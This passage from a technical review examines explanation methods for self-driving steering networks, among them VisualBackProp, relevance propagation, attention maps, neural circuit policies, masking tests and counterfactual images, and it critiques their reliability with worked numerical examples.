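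The blog post handles the sign of a turn by using *y* as the target when the angle is more than 5 degrees to the right and −*y* when it is more than 5 degrees to the left. In between, it uses 1/|*y*|, which is meant to show what keeps the car near the centre. But the slope of 1/|*y*| is the slope of |*y*| times −1/*y*², and that factor is the same for the whole image. After rescaling, the "centre" map for a slight right turn is therefore identical to the map of what pushes left. If the command changes from 0.1 degrees right to 0.1 degrees left, the map switches from highlighting the features that push left to highlighting those that push right.

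The documentation for one heat-map toolkit, *What is Saliency?*, recommends inverting the slopes themselves to see what maintains the current output. This gives the highest values to the smallest slopes, so features with no effect on the steering score highest. *Visualizing attention on self driving car* applies this option to a toy car that was steering left, with an output of −0.93. The map highlighted objects at the far right of the room. When the lane marker was erased from the image, the output became −1.00, and the article concludes that the objects were causing the left turn. This result shows that the car would turn left without the marker, but testing whether the objects caused the turn would require erasing them too.

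### Relevance propagation and the comparison with VisualBackProp

Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the output value and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. If unit *j* has activation *a*ⱼ and sends *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ to unit *k*, whose total input is *z*ₖ, a common version of the rule is

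*R*ⱼ = Σₖ *a*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (*z*ₖ + ε sign(*z*ₖ)) × *R*ₖ

where *R* is a unit's relevance. Suppose unit *k* has a relevance of 0.02 and receives 3 from one unit and 1 from another. With ε = 0, they get 0.015 and 0.005. Apart from what goes to the units' constants, nothing is lost, so the pixels' relevances add up to the steering command. The small number ε prevents a division by almost zero when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

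Relevance propagation uses the weights and the output, so its maps have positive and negative values. It needs just one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every possible image can get different relevance maps, because their internal units split the computation differently.

NVIDIA's group compared VisualBackProp with relevance propagation because Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had found that relevance propagation explained image classifiers better than gradients did. The group reported that the two methods produced very similar maps of the Udacity images. On the same laptop chip, relevance propagation took 24.6 milliseconds per image and VisualBackProp took 2.0.

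The timing result is clear, at least for that hardware and software. The similarity is harder to interpret because the group judged it by eye, noting that no standard measure of a heat map's quality existed. The group also set ε to 100, following Samek and colleagues. With that value, the unit in the example passes on only 4% of its relevance, while a unit with a total input of 400 passes on 80%. Relevance therefore flows mainly through units with large totals. When those totals are positive, these are also the most active units, which are the ones VisualBackProp highlights. This may partly explain why the maps looked alike. If so, their similarity is weak evidence that either method had found what controlled the steering.

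### A faded lane line

A very simple network shows how far the methods can differ. Its one feature map detects painted lines. A line on the left adds 0.01 times its brightness to the curvature, and a line on the right subtracts 0.01 times its brightness. When both lines have a brightness of 1, the car drives straight. If the right-hand line fades to 0.5, the curvature becomes 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005, and the car begins a gentle right turn with a radius of 200 metres.

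| Method | Left line | Right line |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, ε = 0 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with both lines bright | 0 | 0.005 |

Most of the methods highlight the left line, which hasn't changed. Only the last row attributes the turn to the faded line. The gradient is the same as before the line faded, and Grad-CAM is blank because the two slopes average to zero.

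When the lines were equally bright, their contributions of 0.01 and −0.01 cancelled. Anyone who added up the contributions over the whole road would have concluded that the road had no influence, even though the car was staying in its lane by balancing one line against the other. Signed maps should therefore show the two directions separately. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does this for images of tissue by colouring evidence for a diagnosis red and evidence against it blue. A steering map could similarly use one colour for right and another for left.

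Ranking pixels from the most positive contribution to the most negative puts those that push hardest to the left last, behind pixels that do nothing. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses absolute values when it scores explanations of regression outputs. This puts the influential pixels first but discards the direction, so the ranking can show which pixels matter but not why the car went left.

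A command to drive straight has a value of zero, which causes problems for methods that start from the output *y*. With any positive ε, relevance propagation has nothing to distribute when *y* = 0, so the whole map is blank. VisualBackProp doesn't have this problem, since it never uses *y*.

In a classifier, a score near zero can mean that there is no evidence for the class, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. In a steering network, zero is an instruction to drive straight. If a black image produces a zero, using it as the baseline explains why the car is turning rather than driving straight. However, the network might just as well respond to a black image with a slight left turn.

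Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much a heat map depends on the baseline, using a network that estimated the global temperature from a map of local temperatures. Its estimate for 2022 was 15.4 °C. When the baseline was a map of zeros, for which the network's output was about 0 °C, the largest contributions came from a wide band around the equator. When it was the average map for 1850–1880, which gave 14.1 °C, the tropics mattered little and regions such as the Himalayas stood out. When it was the average for 2070–2100, which gave 18 °C, most of the contributions were negative. All three heat maps are correct, but they explain different things, namely why 2022 was warmer than 0 °C, warmer than 1850–1880 and cooler than 2070–2100.

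For a car in a bend, the baseline could be a similar image of a straight road or the view a second earlier, depending on the contrast one wants to explain. Some methods have a fixed baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that standard relevance propagation assumes a baseline of zero, so a pixel with a value of zero can't receive relevance. If zero stands for black, a dark ditch would be missing from the map even if the network steered by its darkness.

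Subtracting a reference command from the output isn't enough, because *y* − 0.01 has the same slope as *y*, so neither the gradient nor the Grad-CAM map changes. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, found much the same for relevance propagation, where the subtraction only changes a constant in the last layer. They propose either training a second network to reproduce the difference or rewriting the last layers so that the difference passes through them. Rewriting the layers preserves the network's function, but a second network may rely on different cues from the original.

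### Heat maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still apply these methods to driving networks, including PilotNet. For instance, in *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues averaged integrated-gradient maps over many images to compare how much the left, centre and right of the road influenced steering. Averaging suits questions about a network's general behaviour, since a single map may reflect a peculiarity of one scene.

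Newer models usually output a trajectory, so one first has to reduce it to a single number. *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the sum of the 36 by 36 grid of values that its network predicts. A sum would work poorly for the curvatures of a planned path, because in a lane change to the left the car curves left and then right, and the curvatures add up to about zero. The car's sideways position at the end of the manoeuvre is a better target. For a planner that scores candidate trajectories, one can use the difference between the scores of two of them.

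*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) applies Grad-CAM to a network that predicts how an off-road vehicle will move. It traces the gradients of one coordinate of the first predicted position back to the last layer of the part that processes a bird's-eye view of the terrain. The researchers chose that coordinate because the maps for other outputs and later moments looked similar. They used either the ReLU, which keeps only what raises the coordinate, or the absolute value, which also keeps what lowers it.

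*Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) presents separate Grad-CAM maps for a driving model's planning, object detection, motion prediction and road mapping. The maps cover the three front cameras and show the model with and without an extra stage of training. Keeping the outputs separate is important because, as with comma.ai's lane lines, a convincing map for detection doesn't explain the planned path.

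## Driving networks built to show where they look

Heat maps estimate how a trained network uses an image. Some researchers instead design the network so that one stage of its computation is easy to read. One option is to have it predict quantities chosen by people, such as lane curvature and the distance to the car ahead, which a simple controller uses to compute the steering. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, object that this may make the steering less accurate and that it limits explanations to those quantities. They trained a network to steer directly from pixels, but added an attention mechanism, which computes a weight for each region of the image and multiplies the region's features by it.

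### Attention weights that sum to one

The network receives an image of 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers modelled on PilotNet's turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 positions, and each position *i* has a list of 64 feature values, *x*ᵢ. The next part is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one video frame to the next, so the steering can depend on earlier frames. A small layer computes a score *e*ᵢ for each position from *x*ᵢ and the LSTM's previous state. The attention weight is

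αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*₂₀₀))

The 200 weights are all positive and sum to 1, so more attention to one region means less for the others. The network multiplies each *x*ᵢ by αᵢ, and the LSTM uses the results to compute 1/*r*, which is also PilotNet's output. Earlier attention models added the weighted lists together, but Kim and Canny kept them separate to preserve each region's position, which matters for steering.

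An attention map is the grid of weights, enlarged to the size of the image and blurred slightly. The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead.

Kim and Canny used more than 1.2 million frames, about 16 hours of driving, from the companies Comma.ai and Udacity and from HCE, a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. The table gives the mean steering-angle error, in degrees, on test recordings. The constant λ sets the strength of a training penalty meant to spread attention over more of the image.

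| Network after the convolutional layers | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers, no attention | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.12 |
| LSTM, no attention | 2.58 | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| LSTM with attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 | 1.18 | 4.15 |
| LSTM with attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 4.17 |
| LSTM with attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 | 1.20 | 4.19 |

Attention reduced the error a little on the HCE recordings and made almost no difference on the other two sets. But these were open-loop tests, so they don't show whether the networks would have driven equally well.

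### Discarding regions that make no difference

Kim and Canny did not regard the attention map as a finished explanation. In their view, attention has to pick out everything that might matter and leave the verdict to later layers. The network may attend to trees in a part of the image where road signs often appear, only for the later layers to find no sign there. They therefore added a procedure they call causal filtering:

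1. Scatter 500 random points over the attention map, with more points where the weights are higher.
2. Group densely packed points into clusters, across neighbouring frames as well as within each frame, and drop isolated points.
3. Draw an outline around each cluster.
4. Set all the pixels inside one outline to zero and run the network again.
5. Keep the cluster if the prediction gets worse, and discard it otherwise.

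This removed 62% of the clusters on the Comma.ai recordings and 58% on the HCE recordings. By this test, more than half of the regions the attention map would have shown a passenger made no difference.

Step 5 of the test has a flaw. Kim and Canny wanted to find the regions that affect the network's output, but this step measures whether masking a region makes the prediction worse. Suppose the driver's curvature is 0.010 and a shadow raises the network's output to 0.014. Masking the shadow returns the output to 0.010, so the prediction improves and the procedure discards the shadow. An engineer looking for the cause of the mistake would not find it on the map. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the mask, instead of comparing each to the driver's curvature, would keep the shadow.

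Masking one cluster at a time can also miss redundant cues. If the network can steer by either lane line, masking only one doesn't change the steering, so the map omits both.

The map is also less precise than it looks. Each weight is displayed over a block of 8 by 8 pixels, but because the convolutional filters overlap, the features at that position can depend on a patch more than 50 pixels across. The features behind a bright block may therefore come from something well outside it.

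### Whether attention weights are explanations

Displaying attention weights has since become common. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn list several driving models, including TransFuser and InterFuser, whose developers display these weights to show what most influenced a decision. Language researchers have argued about whether this is a legitimate use of attention weights.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that classify text. They found that the attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither set can be taken as the reason for it.

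An invented steering network with three regions illustrates both points. The fourth column gives the curvature each region would add if it had all the attention, calculated from the region's features and the later weights. Positive values mean steering right.

| Region | Score | Attention | Effect per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 0.665 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Lane line | 1 | 0.245 | 0.04 | 0.0098 |
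| Kerb | 0 | 0.090 | −0.04 | −0.0036 |
| Total | | 1.000 | | 0.0065 |

The tree gets two thirds of the attention but contributes only about 5% of the curvature. The kerb gets the least attention but has a considerable effect, and its weight doesn't show that it steers the car left. Attention weights of 0.100, 0.531 and 0.369 would produce the same curvature, with the tree getting only a tenth of the attention.

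Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had found the alternative weights separately for each input, after training, whereas a real network computes its attention from the input using parameters learned together with all the others. There may be no trained network that would produce the weights 0.100, 0.531 and 0.369 for this scene. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a second, simpler model than the originals. They concluded that attention can sometimes serve as an explanation, depending on what one wants from an explanation, and proposed tests for deciding when.

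For steering, the critics have the better case. An attention weight describes one multiplication inside the network, but explaining why the car turned right means finding what made the network steer right and by how much. That also requires the features and the later weights, or a test such as causal filtering. A region with a weight near zero can still affect the steering, because the exponential function used to compute the weights never reaches zero, and because Kim and Canny's LSTM starts each sequence from an unweighted average of the features at all 200 positions.

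### A control network of 19 neurons

Another way to make a network readable is to shrink the part that controls the steering. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) put a control network of 19 neurons, which they call a neural circuit policy, after a set of convolutional layers. Hasani (2020) gives the details in the doctoral thesis underlying the article, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*.

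The design loosely follows the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The convolutional layers reduce each image to 32 numbers. These feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed one motor neuron that produces the steering command. A random procedure connects each neuron to only a few in the next layer and makes each connection either excitatory or inhibitory. The command neurons also connect to one another, which gives the network a short memory. There are 253 connections, compared with 24,640 in the LSTM that Hasani tested alongside it.

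Each neuron's state *x* changes over time according to

*C* d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*x*₀ − *x*) + Σⱼ *w*ⱼσⱼ(*E*ⱼ − *x*)

where *x*₀ is the resting state, *C*, *g* and *w*ⱼ are constants, and σⱼ runs from 0 to 1 as the neuron at the other end of connection *j* becomes more active. Each active connection pulls *x* towards its own target value *E*ⱼ. The time the neuron takes to respond is roughly *C*/(*g* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼσⱼ), so it reacts faster when its inputs are active. If *C* and *g* are both 1 and the sum rises from 0 to 3, the response becomes four times as fast. One can therefore plot two quantities for every neuron along a drive, its state and its reaction time.

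Hasani made such plots for a car on a private test track. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

The plots support a weaker claim because, as with ALVINN's hidden units, they show when a neuron is active but not how the car would steer without it. Wang and colleagues' later study provides that kind of evidence by removing units one at a time. A version of the study with a different title, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), identifies the unit that made finer distinctions to the right of the lane centre as a neuron in a neural circuit policy.

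### The part in front of the 19 neurons

The main objection to calling the whole system interpretable is that the 19 neurons receive the output of the convolutional layers, not the image itself. Those layers have 79,420 parameters and the control network has 1,065, so almost 99% of the parameters are in layers that resemble any other vision network. We may know that an interneuron becomes active in left turns because certain of its 32 inputs are high. But those inputs are unlabeled, and finding out what they respond to on the road is the same problem as in PilotNet.

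The size comparison also depends on whether the convolutional layers are counted. In *New deep learning models*, an announcement from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, Lechner describes the control networks as up to three orders of magnitude smaller than earlier models would have allowed. With the convolutional layers included, the system has about 80,000 parameters, while the PilotNet-style network in Hasani's tests has about 5 million, or 63 times as many.

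The group's best-known claim, according to Hasani, is that the network focused on the kerbside and the horizon, as a careful driver would, while a purely convolutional network focused on the roadside and ignored the road. The thesis describes the maps behind this claim as the "learned causal structure" of the task. But Hasani made them by applying VisualBackProp only to the convolutional layers, so they leave out the 19 neurons and, as with PilotNet, can't show what affected the steering.

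The control network can still influence the maps indirectly, because training adjusts both parts together. Hasani therefore compared the maps to see how similar convolutional layers develop under different control networks. But the convolutional layers in front of the 19 neurons also had one-twentieth the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of those in the other networks. They trained for 55 passes through the data, compared with 12 for the LSTM's layers. Either difference could have changed what the layers learned to detect.

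The evidence for robustness is more direct. The researchers trained each network on about 94 minutes of driving on the test track, then let it steer a real car there at 16 kilometres per hour. A person took over whenever the car left the road. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the camera images, and the car left the road less often with the neural circuit policy than with the other networks. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of more than half the brightness range.

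The test was also narrow. The track was a private road without lane markings, and each type of network made only a few runs at each noise level. The noise changed at random from frame to frame, so a network with memory can average some of it away. The result may not carry over to sun glare or a dirty lens, which affects many frames in the same way.

### Feature maps that respond to different places

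Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) tried to make the convolutional part easier to interpret. They started from TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction), which drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera, the car's speed and navigation instructions. TCP predicts a trajectory and direct control commands, then blends the two. Their version, DTCP, keeps this design but is trained with an added error term that pushes feature maps to respond to different places.

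For feature map *l*, let *m*ˡᵢⱼ be the activation at position (*i*, *j*). The first step turns the map into shares that sum to 1, then scales them by how active the map is overall:

*s*ˡᵢⱼ = exp(*m*ˡᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(*m*ˡ) × (average activation of map *l*) / (highest average of any map)

The extra term takes the largest share at each position and adds them up with a minus sign:

*L* = −Σᵢⱼ maxₗ *s*ˡᵢⱼ

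Suppose two equally active maps have two positions each. If both have shares of 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the largest shares at the two positions are 0.9 and 0.1, so *L* is −1. If both maps are spread evenly, *L* is also −1. If one map has 0.9 on the left and the other has 0.9 on the right, *L* falls to −1.8. Since training reduces the error, it favours maps that are each concentrated in one place and differ from one another.

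The researchers tested the network on the LAV routes, a public set of simulated drives, and on the hidden routes of the CARLA Leaderboard. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions. The figures below the driving score are events per kilometre.

| | LAV: TCP | LAV: DTCP | Leaderboard: TCP | Leaderboard: DTCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.10 | 61.87 | 58.56 | 70.74 |
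| Route completed (%) | 88.39 | 98.35 | 83.14 | 95.60 |
| Hitting vehicles | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Hitting fixed objects | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Running red lights | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Running stop signs | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Getting stuck | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

DTCP drove better overall than the original network but ran more stop signs on the LAV routes. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to speed. Most stop signs on those routes are painted on the road and are visible only briefly, and the simulator counts a stop when the car slows to 2 metres per second in the right area. The original network drove more hesitantly, so it met this condition more often by accident.

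The gain depends on the weight given to the extra term. The researchers tried six weights from 0.5 down to 0.000005, each a tenth of the one before, and got driving scores of 42.9, 55.6, 48.2, 44.0, 60.4 and 52.7. Four of the six are below TCP's 53.1. The scores also go up and down instead of rising to a single peak, which suggests that chance in training had a large effect. The researchers repeated the test drives, but measuring that effect would require training several networks with the same setting. They also used the LAV routes to choose the weight, which makes the improvement there less convincing. The Leaderboard result is better evidence because its routes are secret. Adding the same term to TransFuser also raised that model's LAV score from 19.7 to 29.6.

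It is less clear whether the network became more readable. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn drew heat maps with EigenCam, which finds the dominant pattern in a layer's features, and compared them with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In the simulator's Town 1, the maps covered 30% of these objects' area with DTCP and 9% with TCP. But the share of the highlighted area that lay on the objects was 2% with both.

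Together, these figures suggest that the highlighted area grew without becoming more selective for the objects. Suppose the objects occupy 100 pixels. A map that highlights 500 pixels, 10 of them on the objects, covers 10% of the objects, and 2% of its highlighted area is on them. A map that highlights 1,500 pixels, 30 of them on the objects, covers 30%, but the share of its highlighted area on them is still 2%. Some of the growth may be useful, since the new maps also overlapped much more with the road surface, which a driver needs to see.

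EigenCam, like VisualBackProp, doesn't use the steering output, so the researchers also measured the correlation between the amount of highlighting and the steering. For the direct control commands, it was 0.122 with the new network, DTCP, and −0.223 with the original, TCP. They interpret the positive sign as evidence that DTCP's attention is on relevant cues. But based on the squared correlations, highlighting accounted for 1.5% of the variation in steering with DTCP and 5% with TCP, so by this measure TCP's maps were more closely related to its steering.

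### Whether readability costs driving quality

The experiments above give little support to the trade-off between performance and interpretability that Bojarski and colleagues saw in PilotNet. Kim and Canny's errors stayed about the same with attention, and DTCP scored higher than the network it was based on. In Hasani's open-loop tests on about five hours of recordings from the Boston area, the mean squared error was 3.22 for the neural circuit policy, 3.17 for a 64-unit LSTM and 4.28 for the PilotNet-style network. The errors varied so much between test sets that the neural circuit policy and the LSTM are effectively tied.

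The restriction on the wiring may even have helped, because a network with fewer connections has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. The error rose to 5.18 when Hasani connected all of the policy's neurons to one another, and was 5.19 with random wiring that ignored the four-layer plan.

The choice of control network may matter little in easy tasks. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) compares an attention-based control network with several alternatives in the same driving model. In a simple racing simulator, every version picked the right steering action from a fixed set about 80% of the time, and the best reached 80.72%. If accuracy is the same, it makes sense to use the version that is easier to interpret.

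Making networks easier to read could still lower the performance of the best driving systems. The two highest-scoring systems on the CARLA Leaderboard when Mirzaie and Rosenhahn checked it, ReasonNet and InterFuser, scored 79.95 and 76.18, compared with DTCP's 70.74. They used several cameras and a laser scanner, so the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. A fair test would add the same restriction to a model of that size and measure what changed. The experiments so far have also tested only modest restrictions, which leave most of the network as hard to read as before. They don't show how a much greater restriction, such as replacing all of a network's vision layers with something a person could follow, would affect driving performance.

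## Testing an explanation by changing the image

If a heat map is right that a lane line influences the steering, changing the line should change the steering command, and an equally large change to an unimportant part of the image should not. One can therefore test a heat map or an attention map without knowing how the method behind it works. The test has four steps:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts, including the direction of the effect. For example, if the left-hand lane line pushes the steering to the right, removing it should make the car steer further left.
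2. Change that part of the image and nothing else. If the network also receives the car's speed or route, keep those the same.
3. Run the network again and subtract the original output from the new one.
4. Make control changes of equal size elsewhere in the image and measure their effects in the same way.

Step 4 is needed because changing any part of the image usually shifts a large network's output a little. "Equal size" should refer to the change in pixel values as well as the area. Moving a patch of clear sky ten pixels to the left barely changes the image, so it is a poor control for moving a lane line.

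### NVIDIA's shift experiment

Bojarski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PilotNet in 2017. They counted every pixel above a threshold in the heat map as salient, then widened the salient regions by 30 pixels, because units deep in the network respond to large areas of the image. All other pixels counted as background. Using 200 images, they shifted only the salient regions sideways, only the background, or the whole image. For each size of shift, they plotted the median change in PilotNet's output, 1/*r*.

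Shifting the salient regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and the change was proportional to the size of the shift. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The whole-image shift is a useful comparison because it roughly imitates the view from a car further to one side of the road, where the steering has to change.

The highlighted regions and their surroundings therefore contained most of what PilotNet used to locate the road. The heat maps alone could not show this, since VisualBackProp never uses the steering output. But widening the regions makes the result less specific, because a line one pixel wide becomes a band 61 pixels wide. The group does not report how much of the image the salient regions covered. If the background was mostly sky and plain asphalt, moving it would have changed few pixel values, and a simple edge detector might have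 passed the same test. Repeating the experiment with regions from an edge detector, or with random regions of the same area, would show how much the heat map added.

The experiment also moved all the salient objects together, so it can't separate the effect of a lane line from that of a parked car, or the effect of the ditch from that of the road edge on Pomerleau's dirt road. Separating these effects would require moving each object on its own.

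### Masking two patches out of ten

Covering part of an image is easier than moving that part. Suppose a network steers right with a curvature of 0.010 per metre, and we divide the image into ten patches. Covering the patch with the lane line lowers the curvature by 0.006, covering the kerb lowers it by 0.003, and covering a car ahead lowers it by 0.001. Covering any of the other seven patches has no effect, and covering several patches at once lowers the curvature by the sum of their separate effects.

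A heat map highlights the lane line and a tree. Masking both lowers the curvature by 0.006, to 0.004. As a control, we mask two patches at random. The average effect across the 45 possible pairs is 0.002, a third of the highlighted pair's effect. But 9 of the 45 pairs include the lane line, and each of them lowers the curvature by at least 0.006, so a random choice would do at least as well as the heat map one time in five. If the map had highlighted the lane line and the kerb, the change would have been 0.009, which only 1 pair in 45 achieves. It therefore helps to look at the whole range of random results as well as their average, and to mask each highlighted region separately, which would show that the tree has no effect.

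Random masks also help when the mask itself affects the steering. Suppose every black patch raises the curvature by 0.002, wherever it is. Masking the lane line and the tree now lowers the curvature by only 0.002, and someone without a control might conclude that neither matters much. But the average random pair now raises the curvature by 0.002, so the difference is still 0.004. The control removes the mask's own effect completely only if that effect is the same everywhere, and a black patch in the middle of the lane may well have a different effect from one in the sky.

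### Deletion and insertion curves

A heat map ranks all the pixels, so one can test the whole ranking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes the usual procedure for image classifiers. To produce a deletion curve, one starts with the original image, masks the highest-ranked patches first, and records the classifier's confidence after each step. If the ranking is good, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. To produce an insertion curve, one starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a good ranking makes confidence rise quickly.

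A steering network has no confidence score, but one can use the distance from the original command instead:

*D*(*k*) = |*y*ₖ − *y*₀|

where *y*₀ is the original curvature and *y*ₖ is the curvature after masking *k* patches. In a deletion test, a good ranking now gives a large area, because the steering moves away from *y*₀ early. The table shows *D* for the example above, with the average over all ten steps as the measure of area.

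| Order of masking | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Average over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane line, kerb, car, then the rest | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0095 |
| Tree, lane line, kerb, car, then the rest | 0 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |
| Random order, on average | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |

This works because all the patches in the example push the steering the same way. If the car is driving straight because two lane lines balance each other, masking the first line makes *D* jump, and masking the second brings it back to zero. The curve then stays flat, even though the ranking was perfect. The solution is to make two curves. Masking only the patches that the map marks as pushing right should make the car steer further left, and masking only those marked as pushing left should make it steer further right. An insertion curve has a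 related problem on a straight road. If the network's output for an empty image is also zero, *D* is zero before any patches are restored.

### Images unlike any in training

The main objection to masking is that a steering network's training images don't contain black rectangles. When a rectangle covers a lane line, the network may be responding to the rectangle itself, in which case the test reveals little about how the network uses the line.

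Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of mask matters, using a network that classifies breast scans. They covered patches with black, white, or the lowest brightness in the scan. Because the network was a transformer, which passes information between patches by attention, they could also remove patches from the computation by blocking attention to them, without changing the image. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for three heat-map methods and a random ranking.

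| Ranking | Black | Lowest brightness | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masks, all three methods scored about the same as random (HiResCAM slightly worse), but with blocked attention they were all clearly better than random. The black masks evidently damaged the output so much that their placement hardly mattered. The study covers one network with a test accuracy of only 57%, so the exact ranking of the methods may not carry over to driving. The problem with black masks probably also applies to driving, because it doesn't depend on the images being medical.

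Blocking attention answers the objection well for driving models built on transformers. It can't be used on PilotNet, whose convolutional filters need a value for every pixel.

Another answer is to retrain the network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Poolpol and colleagues recount that Hooker and colleagues removed the most salient features, retrained, and found several heat-map methods to be little better than random. But retraining produces a different network, which may have learned to use whatever the masks left uncovered. For example, when Shen and colleagues retrained networks without one colour channel, the networks steered almost as well whichever channel was missing. Retraining shows whether the masked region held information that nothing else in the image could replace, but finding out what the original network used requires testing that network.

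One can also fill the hole with something plausible, such as asphalt where the lane line was. The image then looks more like the training data, but the filling may contain cues of its own. This method therefore needs a control too, such as filling a hole in an empty stretch of road and checking that the steering hardly changes.

### Randomising the weights

Another check keeps the image the same and replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, drawing a new heat map at each step. If the map still highlights the lane lines once all the weights are random, the highlighting must come from the image or the heat-map method rather than from anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced checks of this kind in 2018 and, according to Poolpol and colleagues, found that some heat-map methods can be insensitive to the network's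 weights.

VisualBackProp would fail the first part of this check, because its maps don't depend on PilotNet's three fully connected layers.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, applied the check to a steering network, randomising its weights in stages. Their maps show which pixels a search changed to alter the steering. The rank correlation with the original map fell from 1.00 to 0.44 partway through the randomisation, then rose to 0.56 when all the weights were random. The maps therefore depended substantially on training, but some similarity remained, which Safaei and colleagues attribute to the layout of the image. For two other networks, which marked the drivable area and the lane lines, the maps after randomisation were almost uniform and the correlation was undefined.

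A correlation of 0.56 is hard to interpret without knowing what a good method should produce. Even a random network responds more to edges than to flat areas, so a correct map of what influences it might still resemble the road. Passing the check also proves little, because a method that drew a new random pattern every time would pass perfectly. The check can expose a bad method, but showing that a map marks the right pixels requires changing the image.

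### Counterfactual images

Masking a region of an image shows whether it affects the network's decision, but not which of its properties matter. If masking a traffic light changes the decision, the cause could be the light's colour, position or presence. A counterfactual image is a realistic version of the original, changed just enough to alter the decision. The difference between the two images shows what would have made the network act differently.

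The obvious way to find a counterfactual explanation is to adjust the pixels until the output changes, while keeping the adjustments small. This tends to produce adversarial examples, in which changes too faint for a person to notice reverse the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the two searches are formally equivalent. The difference is that the changes in a counterfactual explanation mean something to a person, which the search formula does not require.

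Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, get around this by searching only among images that an image generator can produce. One network divides the scene into 20 classes, such as road, car and building, to give a layout *S*. Another describes the appearance of each class *c* with a list of numbers, *z*꜀. A generator *G* turns the layout and the lists back into an image. The search then changes the lists to minimise

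loss(*M*(*G*(*S*, *z*)), *target*) + λ Σ꜀ ‖*z*꜀ − *z*꜀⁰‖²

where *M* is the driving network, *z*꜀⁰ is the original appearance, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. The loss is small when *M* makes the target decision. The layout stays fixed, so a traffic light can turn green but can't move.

The network being explained was a classifier that chose between moving forward and stopping. The search reversed the decision in more than 99.5% of cases, often by changing the colour of traffic lights or the brake lights of the car ahead. A user can also restrict the search to one class of object. In one scene, turning the traffic light green was enough to make the network choose to move forward, even though a stopped car blocked the way. In others, green or red gleams on the fronts of buildings reversed the decision.

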